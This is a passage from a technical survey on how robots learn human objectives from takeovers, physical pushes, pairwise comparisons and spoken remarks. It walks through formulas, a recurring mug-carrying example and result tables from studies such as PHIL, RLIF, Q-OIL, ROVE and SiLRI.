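In all four methods, the training data leaves out what the robot would have done if the person had not taken over. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, keep that information. Their method, PHIL, uses a policy that plans 30 steps ahead and replans every 10. The person wears a headset that shows the plan as a coloured path in the room, so they can step in before the robot makes a mistake. During the takeover, the policy keeps planning without moving the arm, and the headset keeps showing the plans.

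In the mug run, new plans appear at steps 120, 130 and 140. The person keeps hold of the controls after seeing the first two plans, so PHIL counts those as rejected. They let go while the plan from step 140 is displayed, so PHIL counts it as accepted and doesn't use it in a pair. PHIL pairs the plan from step 120 with the arm's actual motion in steps 120 to 149, and the plan from step 130 with the motion in steps 130 to 159. The policy itself produced the last ten steps of that second motion, after the person had let go.

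The loss is

imitation loss on the original demonstrations + λ × average of −ln σ(β × (loss of rejected plan − loss of actual motion))

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the loss of a motion measures how badly the policy reproduces it. The second term shrinks as the loss of the actual motion falls relative to that of the rejected plan. This is the noisy-rational formula for a choice between two options, with low loss in place of high reward. However, the person never saw the two options side by side. They might have rejected a plan that was slightly off and then steered the robot through a clumsier motion.

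Across several real tasks, with five correction episodes for each condition, PHIL raised average success from HG-DAgger's 44 percent to 70 percent with one type of policy, and from 58 to 77 percent with a larger pretrained one. But HG-DAgger's corrections came from people without the headset, so this comparison changes two things at once. Jiang and colleagues separated them in a further experiment, with 25 attempts behind each success rate:

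| Corrections | Training | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without preview | Copying | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% |
| With preview | Copying | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% |
| Without preview | Preferences | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| With preview | Preferences | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% |
| Mixed | Copying | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% |
| Mixed | Preferences | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% |

Learning from preferences beat copying only when the person had seen the robot's plan, and even then it was clearly better on only two of the four tasks. Copying a mixture of corrections did better than PHIL on the other two. Preference learning did very badly on mixed data, too consistently to be chance, and there is no obvious explanation. A clearer benefit of the preview was that policies trained on previewed corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements, the same kind of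 fault that made the HG-DAgger car weave.

### A disagreement about step 119

The methods treat the same moments in the mug run very differently:

| Method | Step 60 | Step 119 | Step 130 | Step 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues | Unused | Unused | Action copied | Unused |
| Spencer and colleagues | Good enough | Bad | Action copied | Good enough |
| RLIF, Luo and colleagues | Reward 0 | Reward −1 | Reward 0 | Reward 0 |
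| MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık | Let pass | Let pass | Takeover explained, action copied | Let pass |
| PHIL, Jiang and colleagues | Unused | Unused | Plan rejected, actual motion preferred | Unused |

RLIF and MILE treat step 119 in conflicting ways. RLIF penalizes only that step, while MILE treats it like any other step at which the person didn't intervene, as mild evidence that the robot was doing fine. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that MILE uses only the current state and doesn't allow for people who wait to see whether the robot recovers.

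*Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against treating such steps as acceptable. Success was highest when the moments just after a correction began were given four times their usual weight in training. Extending the extra weight to the moments just before a correction lowered success, and the paper describes those moments as mostly negative data.

### What happens to the robot's plan

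During a push, the robot's plan is still running, so the person can feel it through the arm. The robot can also record the plan and the person's change to it separately. In an ordinary takeover, the plan stops. The person can no longer tell what the robot intends, and the recorded action is entirely the person's, including any clumsiness caused by the joystick.

A running plan also limits what a push can do. The arm that Xu and colleagues used has a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a steady push of 20 newtons moves it 2 centimetres off its plan. Moving it 30 centimetres would take 300 newtons, roughly the force needed to lift 30 kilograms. A push is enough to straighten a mug, but someone who wants the arm to fetch a different mug needs to take over.

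Taking over can itself cause trouble. If the arm is pressing on something, the person has to match its force instantly or the force will jump. The problem is worse with robot hands, and *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls that version a "gesture jump". If a robot hand is gripping a drill while the operator's gloved hand hangs open, the robot hand will open and drop the drill when it starts copying the operator's. In the paper's trials, switching directly to the operator's pose often made the robot drop the tool or release the trigger.

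Their remedy is to make the robot hand copy how the operator's fingers move after the takeover, instead of where they are, so the hand stays still when the operator doesn't move. This cut the average jump in the hand's commands by 99.8 percent on a task with a bread clip, and the robot kept its grip in nearly every trial. Operators did slightly worse at pulling a drill's trigger with this method, succeeding in eight of ten trials, compared with ten of ten under ordinary remote control.

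### Pushes and takeovers compared

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of pushes and takeovers. Their robot had two tasks, standing up books that were lying on a shelf and fitting a belt around two pulleys. They trained a starting policy on 150 demonstrations for each task. It succeeded 40 percent of the time with the books and 20 percent with the belt. They then collected 50 correction episodes with each method, using the same handle on the arm for both. For takeovers, they cleared the robot's pending commands and set its stiffness to zero, so the arm went wherever the person moved it. From each set of corrections they trained a small second policy that adjusts the first one's commands, and they tested every combination 20 times.

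| Task | Starting policy | After takeovers | After pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 40% | 55% | 100% |
| Belt | 20% | 40% | 70% |

The handle was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from whether the robot's plan kept running. The policies trained on takeovers sometimes made large, erratic movements, such as pulling the fingers out before the book could stand. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the abrupt change of control. Pushes led to nine more successes in 20 with the books and six more with the belt, so the belt result in particular needs repeating. The design also suits pushes, because the trained policy adjusts another policy's commands and pushes provide data that consist of adjustments. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the starting policy directly, its average success across the ways of collecting corrections fell below where it had started.

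Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with robot hands. They compared an hour of full takeovers with an hour of shared control, in which the policy keeps running and the operator adds small corrections. Shared control resembles a push, but the operator makes the corrections through gloves fitted with trackers and applies no force to the robot. Over ten attempts at each of three long tasks, the policies trained on shared control generally completed the most sub-goals. The policies trained on full takeovers came second even though those takeovers included the remedy for gesture jumps, so jumps are probably not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues think that corrections made while the policy is running stay closer to the situations it will meet on its own.

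*PAKT* compares two kinds of takeover: guiding the paused arm by hand and steering it with a SpaceMouse, a desktop input device that moves in six directions. With the same robot controller, guiding by hand reduced the total number of interventions during training by 34 to 64 percent across four insertion tasks. With either method, the final policies succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time. One trained operator, who knew which method was in use, made all the corrections, and three of the four tasks had only one training run. The paper also discusses a study by Dall'Alba and Boriero in which 20 people programmed an industrial robot. Using a gamepad took longer than guiding by hand but produced shorter paths with less force. Touching the arm may make a takeover more efficient, but *PAKT* provides no evidence about the value of keeping the plan running.

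All three comparisons measure how well or how efficiently the robot learns a task, not whether it recovered the person's objective. Everyone in Xu and colleagues' study already agreed that the book should end up standing. Their result is good evidence that pushes can be better training data for delicate physical skills, but little evidence of whether a push or a takeover better reveals how high someone likes their mug.

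Spencer and colleagues come closest to testing that, using a simulated expert that scored actions by a weighted sum of features such as distance from obstacles and sharpness of turns. They measured how much worse the robot's choices scored on the expert's scale, and the error was smallest when the robot learned from all three kinds of evidence. They did not include pushes. Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues note that people find it hard to spell out their individual needs in advance. Their 2025 paper on home robots, *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, proposes using people's interventions to learn features that people can understand.

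## What do comparisons and spoken corrections tell a robot?

A person who pushes an arm or takes it over has to produce at least part of the motion they want. Comparing is easier, because a person can pick the better of two recordings without any skill with a joystick or a clear picture of the ideal path. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used comparisons in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* because people find it hard to demonstrate good motions on an arm with many joints, or to give a motion a numerical score. But a comparison can only improve later trips, whereas a push lowers the mug on the current one.

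### One answer, one cut

When the choice set contains only two trajectories, the noisy-rational model becomes

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β × score of A) / [exp(β × score of A) + exp(β × score of B)] = σ(β × (score of A − score of B))

with the same function σ as in PHIL's loss. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper from 1952. Only the difference between the two scores matters. If every trajectory scored 100 points more, every answer would stay the same, so comparisons can rank trajectories but cannot reveal their absolute scores. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, add that comparisons don't determine how much each step of a recording contributed to its score.

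We can reuse the two mug paths from the earlier calculation. Recording A carries the mug at an average height of 40 centimetres along a path 1 metre long. Recording B carries it at 20 centimetres, but the path is 1.1 metres long. Let h be the number of points the person deducts per metre of height, and l the number they deduct per metre of path. Someone who always picks the better recording will pick B if 20 centimetres of height matter more to them than 10 centimetres of path:

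0.2h > 0.1l, or h > l/2

On a chart with l on the horizontal axis and h on the vertical axis, each objective is a point, and h = l/2 is a line through the origin. Picking B rules out every objective below the line. With three features the line becomes a plane, and Jeon and colleagues describe the general case as a hyperplane that cuts the space of possible objectives in half.

Another pair of recordings divides the chart at a different angle. Suppose that in recording C the robot carries the mug at 10 centimetres along a path of 1.3 metres, and the person prefers B to C. Then lowering the mug by a further 10 centimetres is not worth an extra 20 centimetres of path, so h < 2l. Together the answers leave a wedge of objectives in which the weight on height is between half and twice the weight on length. The low-mug objective, with h = 15 and l = 10, lies inside it.

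Because people make mistakes, the robot lowers the probability of the objectives on the wrong side of the line instead of ruling them out. At β = 1, a person with the low-mug objective chooses B over A with probability 0.88, but B over C with probability 0.62, because the scores of B and C differ by only half a point.

An answer with two possible values can carry at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. It carries a full bit only if the robot assigned both answers equal probability beforehand and the person was certain to pick the better recording. If the robot is choosing between the short-path and low-mug objectives, and initially gives the low-mug objective a probability of 20 percent, comparing A with B yields about 0.19 bits on average.

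### Letting the robot choose the question

The robot can choose which pair to show a person for comparison, whereas with a push, the person decides what to object to. Choosing pairs that help the robot learn quickly is called active querying. Finding the best series of pairs is intractable in general, so robots usually look for the best next pair.

Sadigh and colleagues had the robot pick the pair of trajectories that it expected to eliminate the largest volume of possible objectives. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found in *Asking Easy Questions* that this rule can choose questions that are too hard to answer. For example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second, might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would halve the range, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart. The paper also proves that the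 rule's ideal question shows the same trajectory twice. Each answer then has a probability of one half whatever the person wants, so either answer halves the weight of every candidate objective. The rule counts this as eliminating half the volume, although the candidates' relative probabilities haven't changed. The rule had worked in practice because the search usually got stuck on a pair that was better than similar pairs but not the best overall.

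Bıyık and colleagues maximise information gain instead, which they write as

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty about the answer

When the two recordings are identical, the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the person's are both one bit, so the gain is zero. When half of the candidate objectives clearly favour one recording and half clearly favour the other, the robot's uncertainty is still one bit but the person's is close to zero, so the gain is nearly one bit. The robot can also subtract a penalty for the person's time and stop when no remaining question is worth asking. Accepting "About Equal" as a third answer raises the maximum gain from 1 bit to about 1.6.

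Fifteen people tried both rules on simulated driving and tossing tasks, and twelve tried them on a real robot. They answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, and found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. But the researchers had asked everyone to rank the features beforehand, to keep their answers consistent, and someone who hasn't thought about what they want may find the same questions harder. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) also uses information gain, but notes that each question depends on all the earlier answers, so the robot can only ask them one at a time.

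### Asking about things that have not happened

People can push against a motion only while the arm is making it, but the recordings in a comparison can come from a simulator. A person can therefore judge a motion such as swinging a mug over someone's head without the robot performing it.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) generates such cases with a learned model of how the world responds to actions. The method looks for behaviour the robot is unsure how to score, behaviour it scores very highly (in case the score is wrong), behaviour it scores very badly, and behaviour unlike anything the person has judged so far. A penalty for implausible behaviour keeps the results realistic enough for people to understand. In a simulated navigation task, the robot learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting one. Robots trained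 with earlier methods didn't learn to recognise any, and failed 75 percent of the time. The users were also simulated, and they labelled individual steps as good, neutral or unsafe instead of comparing pairs, although according to the paper the method could also use pairs.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had real people compare pairs of driving clips. A person first drove for about five minutes inside a learned copy of a car-racing game, deliberately leaving the road at times, and then compared 500 pairs of clips from those drives, at about 7.1 seconds per pair. The car learned entirely inside the copy, so it never touched the grass in the real game during training. A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained in the game itself, spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass. But a learned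 simulator can show accidents realistically only if its training data includes some. For a robot arm, the paper suggests collecting that data by recording the arm dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones.

Plain comparisons had no clear effect on how safely the trained car drove in the real game, but asking the person for a reason did. The person gave the reason by saying whether each clip was safe. If only one was safe, the training treated the preference for it as certain. If both were safe, the training aimed for only a 75 percent probability that the person would prefer the clip they had picked. Each question took 0.8 seconds longer, and the car drove on the grass significantly less than with plain comparisons. It also slowed down for bends and scored lower on average. These results appear to rest mainly on one person's answers.

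Nayak and colleagues let people attach tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path" to their choices, and train the robot to predict the tags as well as the choices. In simulated off-road driving, the success rate was 77.5 percent, compared with 67.5 percent for a policy trained without any human feedback, so the difference doesn't show how much the tags contributed.

### From a sentence to a set of paths

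People can also give reasons without watching recordings, by telling the robot what is wrong. The simplest grounding is literal, as in the earlier table. "Stay off the rug" stands for all the paths that avoid the rug, and its score is the average of those paths' scores.

A robot told "do not go into the water" can discount standing still, as in the earlier example, by considering what else the person could have said. Researchers call this pragmatic interpretation. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard model of this reasoning, the Rational Speech Acts framework, which explains why people take "I ate some of the cookies" to mean "not all of them". Jeon and colleagues show that their treatment of language is equivalent to this framework.

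Suppose a robot beside a pond can stand still, walk around the pond or wade through it, and the person can say either "do not go into the water" or "stay where you are". A literal listener who hears "do not go into the water" gives standing still and walking around a probability of one half each. One who hears "stay where you are" is certain that the robot should stand still. The framework assumes that the speaker prefers sentences that would make a literal listener more confident of the right meaning. At β = 1, the probability of saying a sentence is proportional to that confidence:

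| What the person wants | Says "do not go into the water" | Says "stay where you are" |
|---|---|---|
| The robot to stand still | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The robot to walk around | 1 | 0 |

If the robot initially assigns equal probability to these two wishes, then after hearing "do not go into the water" it gives standing still a probability of 1/4, compared with 1/2 on the literal reading. At β = 3 the probability falls to 1/10.

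A robot that reads too much into a sentence can do worse than one that takes it literally. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) simulates a listener that uses what it hears in a series of later choices, and finds that a pragmatic listener overgeneralises if it assumes the speaker is thinking further ahead than they are. For example, someone who says "lower" because of one overhanging shelf may not want the mug low everywhere. The paper proposes treating how far ahead the speaker is thinking as another unknown, which makes the robot's conclusions more cautious.

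### What words can express, and what they leave open

Sumers and colleagues distinguish instructions, which name an action, from descriptions, which say how good or bad some feature is. For example, a guide to mushroom picking could say "take the spotted red one" or "blue ones are bad". In simulation, instructions worked better when the listener had one choice to make while the speaker watched, and descriptions worked better when the listener would go on to make many choices alone.

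Like an instruction, a push changes the current path, and the robot has to work out which feature the person cared about. "I don't want hot drinks near electronics" states the reason, and it applies even to a laptop that nobody has brought into the room yet. Sumers and colleagues point out that speakers can warn about rare or dangerous things that aren't present. Words can also set conditions, such as "keep it low unless the children are at the table", and name qualities such as "gentler", which don't correspond to moving the arm in any particular direction. Even an instruction can reveal a more general preference. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) models an utterance as evidence about the objective both directly and through the action it refers to. For example, "Take the low route past the sofa" picks out a route, but it also suggests that the person likes low routes.

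Words are usually vague about amounts. "Lower" could mean 5 centimetres or 39, and it leaves open how fast the mug should descend. A push moves the arm a definite distance, even if people judge that distance poorly, so some systems combine pushes with words.

### "Move farther from the pan"

Remarks such as "move farther from the pan" compare the motion the person has just seen with one they would like better. A group at the University of Southern California, with colleagues at Berkeley, built a system that learns from such remarks. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes the original method. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends it so that the robot also chooses which motion to show.

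The robot first has to learn what the remarks mean. The researchers collected pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first, whether or not anyone would prefer it. One neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. A language model turns each sentence into an arrow in the same space. Training adjusts both to minimise

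−ln σ(sentence arrow · (point for second trajectory − point for first trajectory))

so the arrow for "move farther from the pan" comes to point from trajectories near the pan towards trajectories farther away. On new examples from two simulated tasks, the arrow pointed to the correct side 84.9 and 82.9 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Training also keeps all the arrows close to the same length, which leaves little room to distinguish "a bit farther" from "much farther" by the length of the arrow.

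When someone comments on a trajectory, the robot adds the comment's arrow to that trajectory's point. The new point represents an imaginary improved trajectory, and the robot uses the Bradley–Terry model to learn that the person prefers it to the one they saw. The robot also learns that the person prefers the improved trajectory to those that other comments would have produced, because someone who mentioned the pan could have mentioned speed instead. This is pragmatic reasoning again. In simulation, using both kinds of preference worked better than using either alone.

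Instead of learning an objective, the robot could switch to a trajectory that fits the latest remark. In simulation, this improved the trajectories, but they never became as good as the best ones available. Each step ignored earlier remarks, so the robot could cycle among good trajectories.

To compare remarks with plain comparisons, Yang and colleagues asked ten people to teach a real arm to take a spoon off a hook without passing over a pan on the stove. Each person gave feedback 20 times by typing remarks and 20 times by choosing between two trajectories, and half of them started with each method. After every five pieces of feedback, they rated the trajectory that the robot currently considered best. Overall, these ratings were significantly higher with remarks, although they dipped between the fifth and tenth. Average survey scores were 23.9 percent higher, and a remark took 11.3 percent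 less time than a comparison, typing included, because people had only one trajectory to watch. Response times varied more with remarks, as some people wrote long sentences. The survey also asked which methods were satisfactory in three respects:

| Satisfactory in this respect | Remarks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 people | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
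| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

This is good evidence that remarks can teach a robot faster than randomly chosen comparisons. But comparisons can teach faster when the pairs are chosen for information gain, and neither paper tested remarks against pairs chosen that way. Remarks also had an advantage because the researchers had already trained the system on 321 trajectories in the same kitchen and 496 sentences about speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon, the same things they told participants to consider. Comparisons don't need this kind of training data, because the robot doesn't have to link words to motions.

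Hirota and colleagues then had the robot use information gain to choose which trajectories to show. With ten new participants, survey scores were 8.31 percent higher than when it showed random trajectories, but the difference in ratings of what it had learned was not statistically significant. The robot showed 20 of only 32 available trajectories, so the random and chosen sets must have overlapped heavily.

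The system treats each remark as being about one feature, and it can interpret references only to objects from its training data. Hirota and colleagues give "Be careful around that stove" as an example of the ambiguous remarks that future work should handle. That remark identifies the stove as the hazard, but not whether the robot should move farther away, slow down or do both.

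## What mistakes do people make when they push or take over?

The word "lower" refers only to height, but pressing down on a mug in a robot's hand moves the whole arm and can tilt the mug too. Suppose the forearm is level, the mug is 40 centimetres from the elbow, and only the elbow bends. Lowering the mug by 20 centimetres then turns the forearm, and the mug with it, by 30 degrees. To keep the mug level, the person would have to turn the wrist joint back by the same amount while pressing down.

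When someone pushes a seven-jointed arm, it usually gives way at several joints at once, by amounts that depend on its posture and where the person presses. Losey and colleagues treat a push as a set of turning forces, one at each joint, and bend the planned path accordingly. If the push causes both a drop and a tilt, the robot treats a path containing both as the intended one, and the force alone cannot show which of the two the person wanted.

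### Updating one weight at a time

In the earlier worked example, a push changed the height feature by −0.30 and the tilt feature by +0.15, and a robot that updated both weights came to prefer a tipped cup. The remedy Losey's group first published in 2018 assumes that a person means to change only one feature at any moment. The robot keeps the largest change and ignores the rest, so the height weight becomes −0.30 and the tilt weight stays at zero. With these weights, the original plan scores −0.24 and the bent path −0.15. A path just as low with the cup level also scores −0.15, so the robot has learned to go lower and has no reason to tip the cup. But it hasn't learned that tipping is bad. For that, it would need another push or a suitable tilt weight from the start.

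Picking the feature that changed most is a shortcut. Ideally, the robot would work out how its best path would change if it altered each weight in turn, and pick the weight whose effect best matches what the person did:

P(person meant feature i) ∝ exp(|effect of weight i on the features · change in the features|)

Calculating those effects takes too long during a push, so Losey and colleagues assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The best match is the feature that changed most. This method requires features on comparable scales, and it fails when a push changes another feature by accident more than it changes the intended one. If the push had lowered the mug by only 0.10 while tipping it by 0.15, the robot would have treated the tilt as the intended correction and ignored the height.

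The researchers first tested the remedy, updating one weight at a time, in simulation on a point robot carrying coffee. The simulated person wanted the coffee closer to the table and did not care how close it came to their own body. When this person pushed perfectly, updating one weight gave the same results as updating every weight. When the pushes were noisy and tended to pull the robot towards the person, the robot that updated every weight wrongly concluded that distance from the person mattered, and the person had to undo this later. The person corrected that robot at 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for the robot that updated one weight at a time. But the researchers had built this error into the simulated pushes, so the simulation cannot show how often real people make it.

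Twelve people then corrected a real arm that carried a cup too high above a table. In one task the height was the only fault, and in the other the arm also held the cup at the wrong angle. Everyone did both tasks with both rules. The experimenters explained how each rule worked but did not suggest any particular way of pushing. Updating one weight at a time had these effects, compared with updating all of them:

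| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and tilt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Cup tilt in the robot's final plan | Closer to ideal | Closer to ideal |
| Cup height in the robot's final plan | Further from ideal | Closer to ideal |

People used about the same force and time with either rule. They thought the robot that updated one weight was better at learning what they meant to change and needed less undoing, but they did not feel significantly more successful at teaching it.

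The worse result for height surprised the researchers. They suggest that the remedy helps more as the teaching task becomes more complex, and say it is not yet clear which rule is better when only one thing is wrong. Their suggestion doesn't explain what causes the pattern. Under the remedy, a robot ignores a change in height whenever the tilt changes more, which could slow its learning about height, but this could happen in both tasks. A robot also doesn't know in advance how many of its weights are wrong, so it can't use that to choose between the rules.

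### Stepping in when progress stalls

People who take over from a robot can misjudge both when to step in and what to do once they have control. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake. Eight people with experience of remote robot operation supervised a simulated arm through two camera views while it learned three tasks, and they could take over with a SpaceMouse. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people were in control for about 40,000 of them.

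To judge these steps, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate the value of every situation. A situation has a higher value if the reference policy would need fewer steps to finish the task from there.

The simulated experts in the RLIF experiments stepped in when their own action would have been better than the robot's. When real people took over, the robot's actions were about as good as at other times, which suggests that people weren't following the same rule. Takeovers differed from other moments in that the value had stopped rising, or had started to fall, over the preceding steps. This was true of all eight people and all three tasks.

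The researchers turned this finding into a model:

P(step in) = α if (value now − value k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

Here k is how far back the person looks, δ is the least progress they will tolerate, and α is the higher of the two probabilities. Suppose the value is 0.99 to the power of the number of steps still needed. If the mug goes from 100 steps away to 80, the value rises from 0.37 to 0.45. If it hovers 100 steps away for 20 steps, the value stays at 0.37. With k at 20 and δ at 0.02, the model predicts a takeover when the mug hovers, although each action wasted only one step.

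The researchers fitted a single k and a single δ for all participants and tasks, then tested the model on data they had held back:

| Model of when people step in | Predicted interventions that happened | Actual interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| At random, at the observed rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| When the current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| When progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |

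The progress model did best, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicted did not happen, so stalled progress only partly explains why people intervene.

Researchers often compare training methods using simulated people, so Teegavarapu and colleagues also tested whether their model would rank methods as real people do. Four people supervised six training methods on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success. Simulated supervisors who followed the progress model produced the same ranking, but those who reacted to poor actions or stepped in at random did not. A random ordering of six methods would match the human ranking only once in 720 times, so the match is unlikely to be luck, but each method's place in the human ranking depends on only eight runs. In those runs, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed.

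Participants, who had learned an intervention protocol beforehand, stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the protocol suggested this criterion, the finding partly reflects their training, but other studies offer some evidence that people use it. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a robot as it explored an area relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping or failing to progress, and one participant deliberately gave it time to sort out the problem. Wang and Fitzgerald found that shuffling the order of recent values made five of their six models worse at predicting when people would step in, which suggests that people respond to a trend. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) reports that people often waited until near the end of a task, when little remained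 to correct.

### Corrections that lose ground

Once in control, people did not reliably choose better actions than the robot. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the person's action had a higher value than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections. A figure of 50 percent would mean that the person's action was no more likely to be better than the robot's.

They also estimated how many steps the task would still take after each action, and divided that by the number after the best action, so a perfect score is 1. Actions during takeovers averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for people's complete demonstrations. The difference may arise partly because a person taking over has to work out what to do from a situation the robot got into. In about 30 percent of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from finishing than when the person stepped in. Another 53 percent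 made progress, but more slowly than the reference policy would have.

Some of these apparent mistakes may be steps towards a different valid solution. If the reference policy grasps an object from the left and the person wants to grasp it from the right, the person's first steps look like a detour. Teegavarapu and colleagues favour this explanation for a related result, in which the robot's final policy chose higher-value actions than people had in the same situations, yet both succeeded about 70 to 80 percent of the time. The percentages may therefore understate how useful the corrections were. But a robot that copies the corrections may average a left-hand grasp and a right-hand grasp and drive straight into the object.

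### Hesitation and inconsistency

Some robots are hard for anyone to take over smoothly. In *ROVE* (2026), a study led by XPENG Robotics, operators wearing a VR headset used motion capture to control the whole body of a humanoid with many-jointed hands. They could not feel what its hands touched. They tried to match the robot's pose before taking control, but skilled operators still often hesitated, pulled the hand back or continued the failing attempt while they adjusted. The researchers call this the adaptation stage. The recovery stage starts when the operator begins to make clear progress.

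HG-DAgger copies both stages. On both of the study's tasks, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster, its final policy did worse than the one it started from and often hesitated too. *ROVE* instead estimates the value of each situation and labels the 30 percent of action sequences that improved most on that estimate. The policy learns from all the sequences, but the labels let the robot favour the better actions when it runs. The value estimate also gives extra weight to better outcomes, so that one clumsy recovery doesn't make a recoverable situation get a low value. Over three rounds of practice and correction, ROVE's success rate rose from 45 to 80 percent on the whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 percent with the toaster.

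People also find some parts of a task harder than others. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined 20 demonstrations of a robot arm hanging a decorative knot on a hook. Operators acted consistently when picking up the knot, but their actions varied widely where the task required precision. During training on this task, HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40 percent as imperfect corrections accumulated.

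The researchers' own method, SiLRI, reached a steady 100 percent success rate after an hour. It keeps the policy close to the person's average action where that person acts consistently, and relies more on the robot's trial and error elsewhere. It was also less sensitive to the operator's skill than HG-DAgger. On a block-pushing task, a skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and an unskilled one needed 125. In one training run with each operator, SiLRI's success rate stayed around 74 percent, while HG-DAgger's averaged 63 percent, with a confidence interval that reached down to 40 percent. Two runs are too few to say much about operators in general.

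Zhao and colleagues found that the timing of takeovers affected training so much that they wrote rules for their operators:

1. Take over completely for the first three to five attempts and finish the task each time.
2. When the robot later goes badly off course, leave it alone until the attempt times out.
3. If it goes badly off course twice in the same place, step in on the next attempt at the earliest point where the error begins.
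4. If it fails five times in a row, do the whole task for it again.

They had found that stepping in at every minor mistake made the policy rely too much on help. They acknowledge that operators can't follow the rules strictly, but following them even loosely changes what the evidence means. Under the second rule, a person leaves the robot alone because it is badly wrong. A method that treats being left alone as approval, such as the one Spencer and colleagues proposed, would learn the opposite of what the person thinks.

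### Finding the mistake before the takeover

If people wait for progress to stall before taking over, the robot's mistake often comes earlier than the step just before the takeover. In *ROVE*'s toaster task, operators mostly stepped in after the robot had failed three to five times to insert the bread. Suppose the arm in the mug run turns towards the laptop at step 90, and the person waits until step 120 to see whether it will turn back. The mistake is at step 90, and step 119 only continues on that course.

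Spencer and colleagues' 15-step window begins at step 105, after the turn, so their method would treat the turn as good enough. RLIF's penalty reaches the turn, where discounting has reduced it from −1 to −0.75, but it also reaches step 80, before anything went wrong, where it is −0.68. The robot can distinguish the turn from the earlier steps only by comparing many runs, including some in which the same early steps did not lead to a takeover.

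In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) tried a longer window, treating all 30 steps before a takeover as bad in simulated driving. The policy performed poorly, which they attribute to the window's mixture of good and bad steps. They suggest people step in late because they are distracted, because small errors become visible only as they add up, or because they increasingly trust the robot to recover.

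One method assumes that a person takes over when the total cost of the recent steps exceeds what they will tolerate. The person rates how late each takeover was on a scale from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash they could not prevent. The method then compares stretches of driving, on the basis that one that led to a takeover must have a higher total cost than one that didn't, provided the person was at least as tolerant during the stretch that led to the takeover. Each comparison concerns only the totals, but the robot can combine many of them to work out which steps had high costs.

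On a simulated highway with human supervision, the resulting policy crashed or left the road in 34 percent of runs, compared with 85 percent for HG-DAgger. The method also had access to extra unsupervised runs, and without them the rate was 50 percent. With rougher ratings of lateness, the rate was 58 percent. At a simulated intersection, the advantage was much smaller, with a rate of 40 percent compared with 45 percent for HG-DAgger. In a separate test with a simulated humanoid and a simulated expert, Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on either early or late takeovers, in equal amounts. Its average score was 4,165 with early takeovers and 3,343 with late ones.

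The moment of takeover may not exactly separate the robot's failure from the person's recovery, either. *ROVE* places a large penalty at the end of the adaptation stage, so the operator's hesitation counts as part of the failure. With otherwise identical settings, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success on the whiteboard from 65 to 50 percent, a difference of three trials in 20.

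A robot should learn to avoid the steps that led to a takeover, so its training should not credit those steps for the person's correction. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a bonus for steps under human control, to encourage it to explore what people did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this bonus would also raise the value of the situations leading up to the takeover, and so reinforce the behaviour that made the person step in. They avoid this by estimating future value separately, without the bonus. When they removed this separation in simulation, the robot succeeded less often with larger bonuses.

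## How should a robot allow for human error in each channel?

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people who take over from a robot often choose actions no better than its own. A robot that learns from such corrections needs an estimate of how often they are wrong. In the noisy-rational model, the rationality coefficient β provides this estimate.

### What one mistake costs

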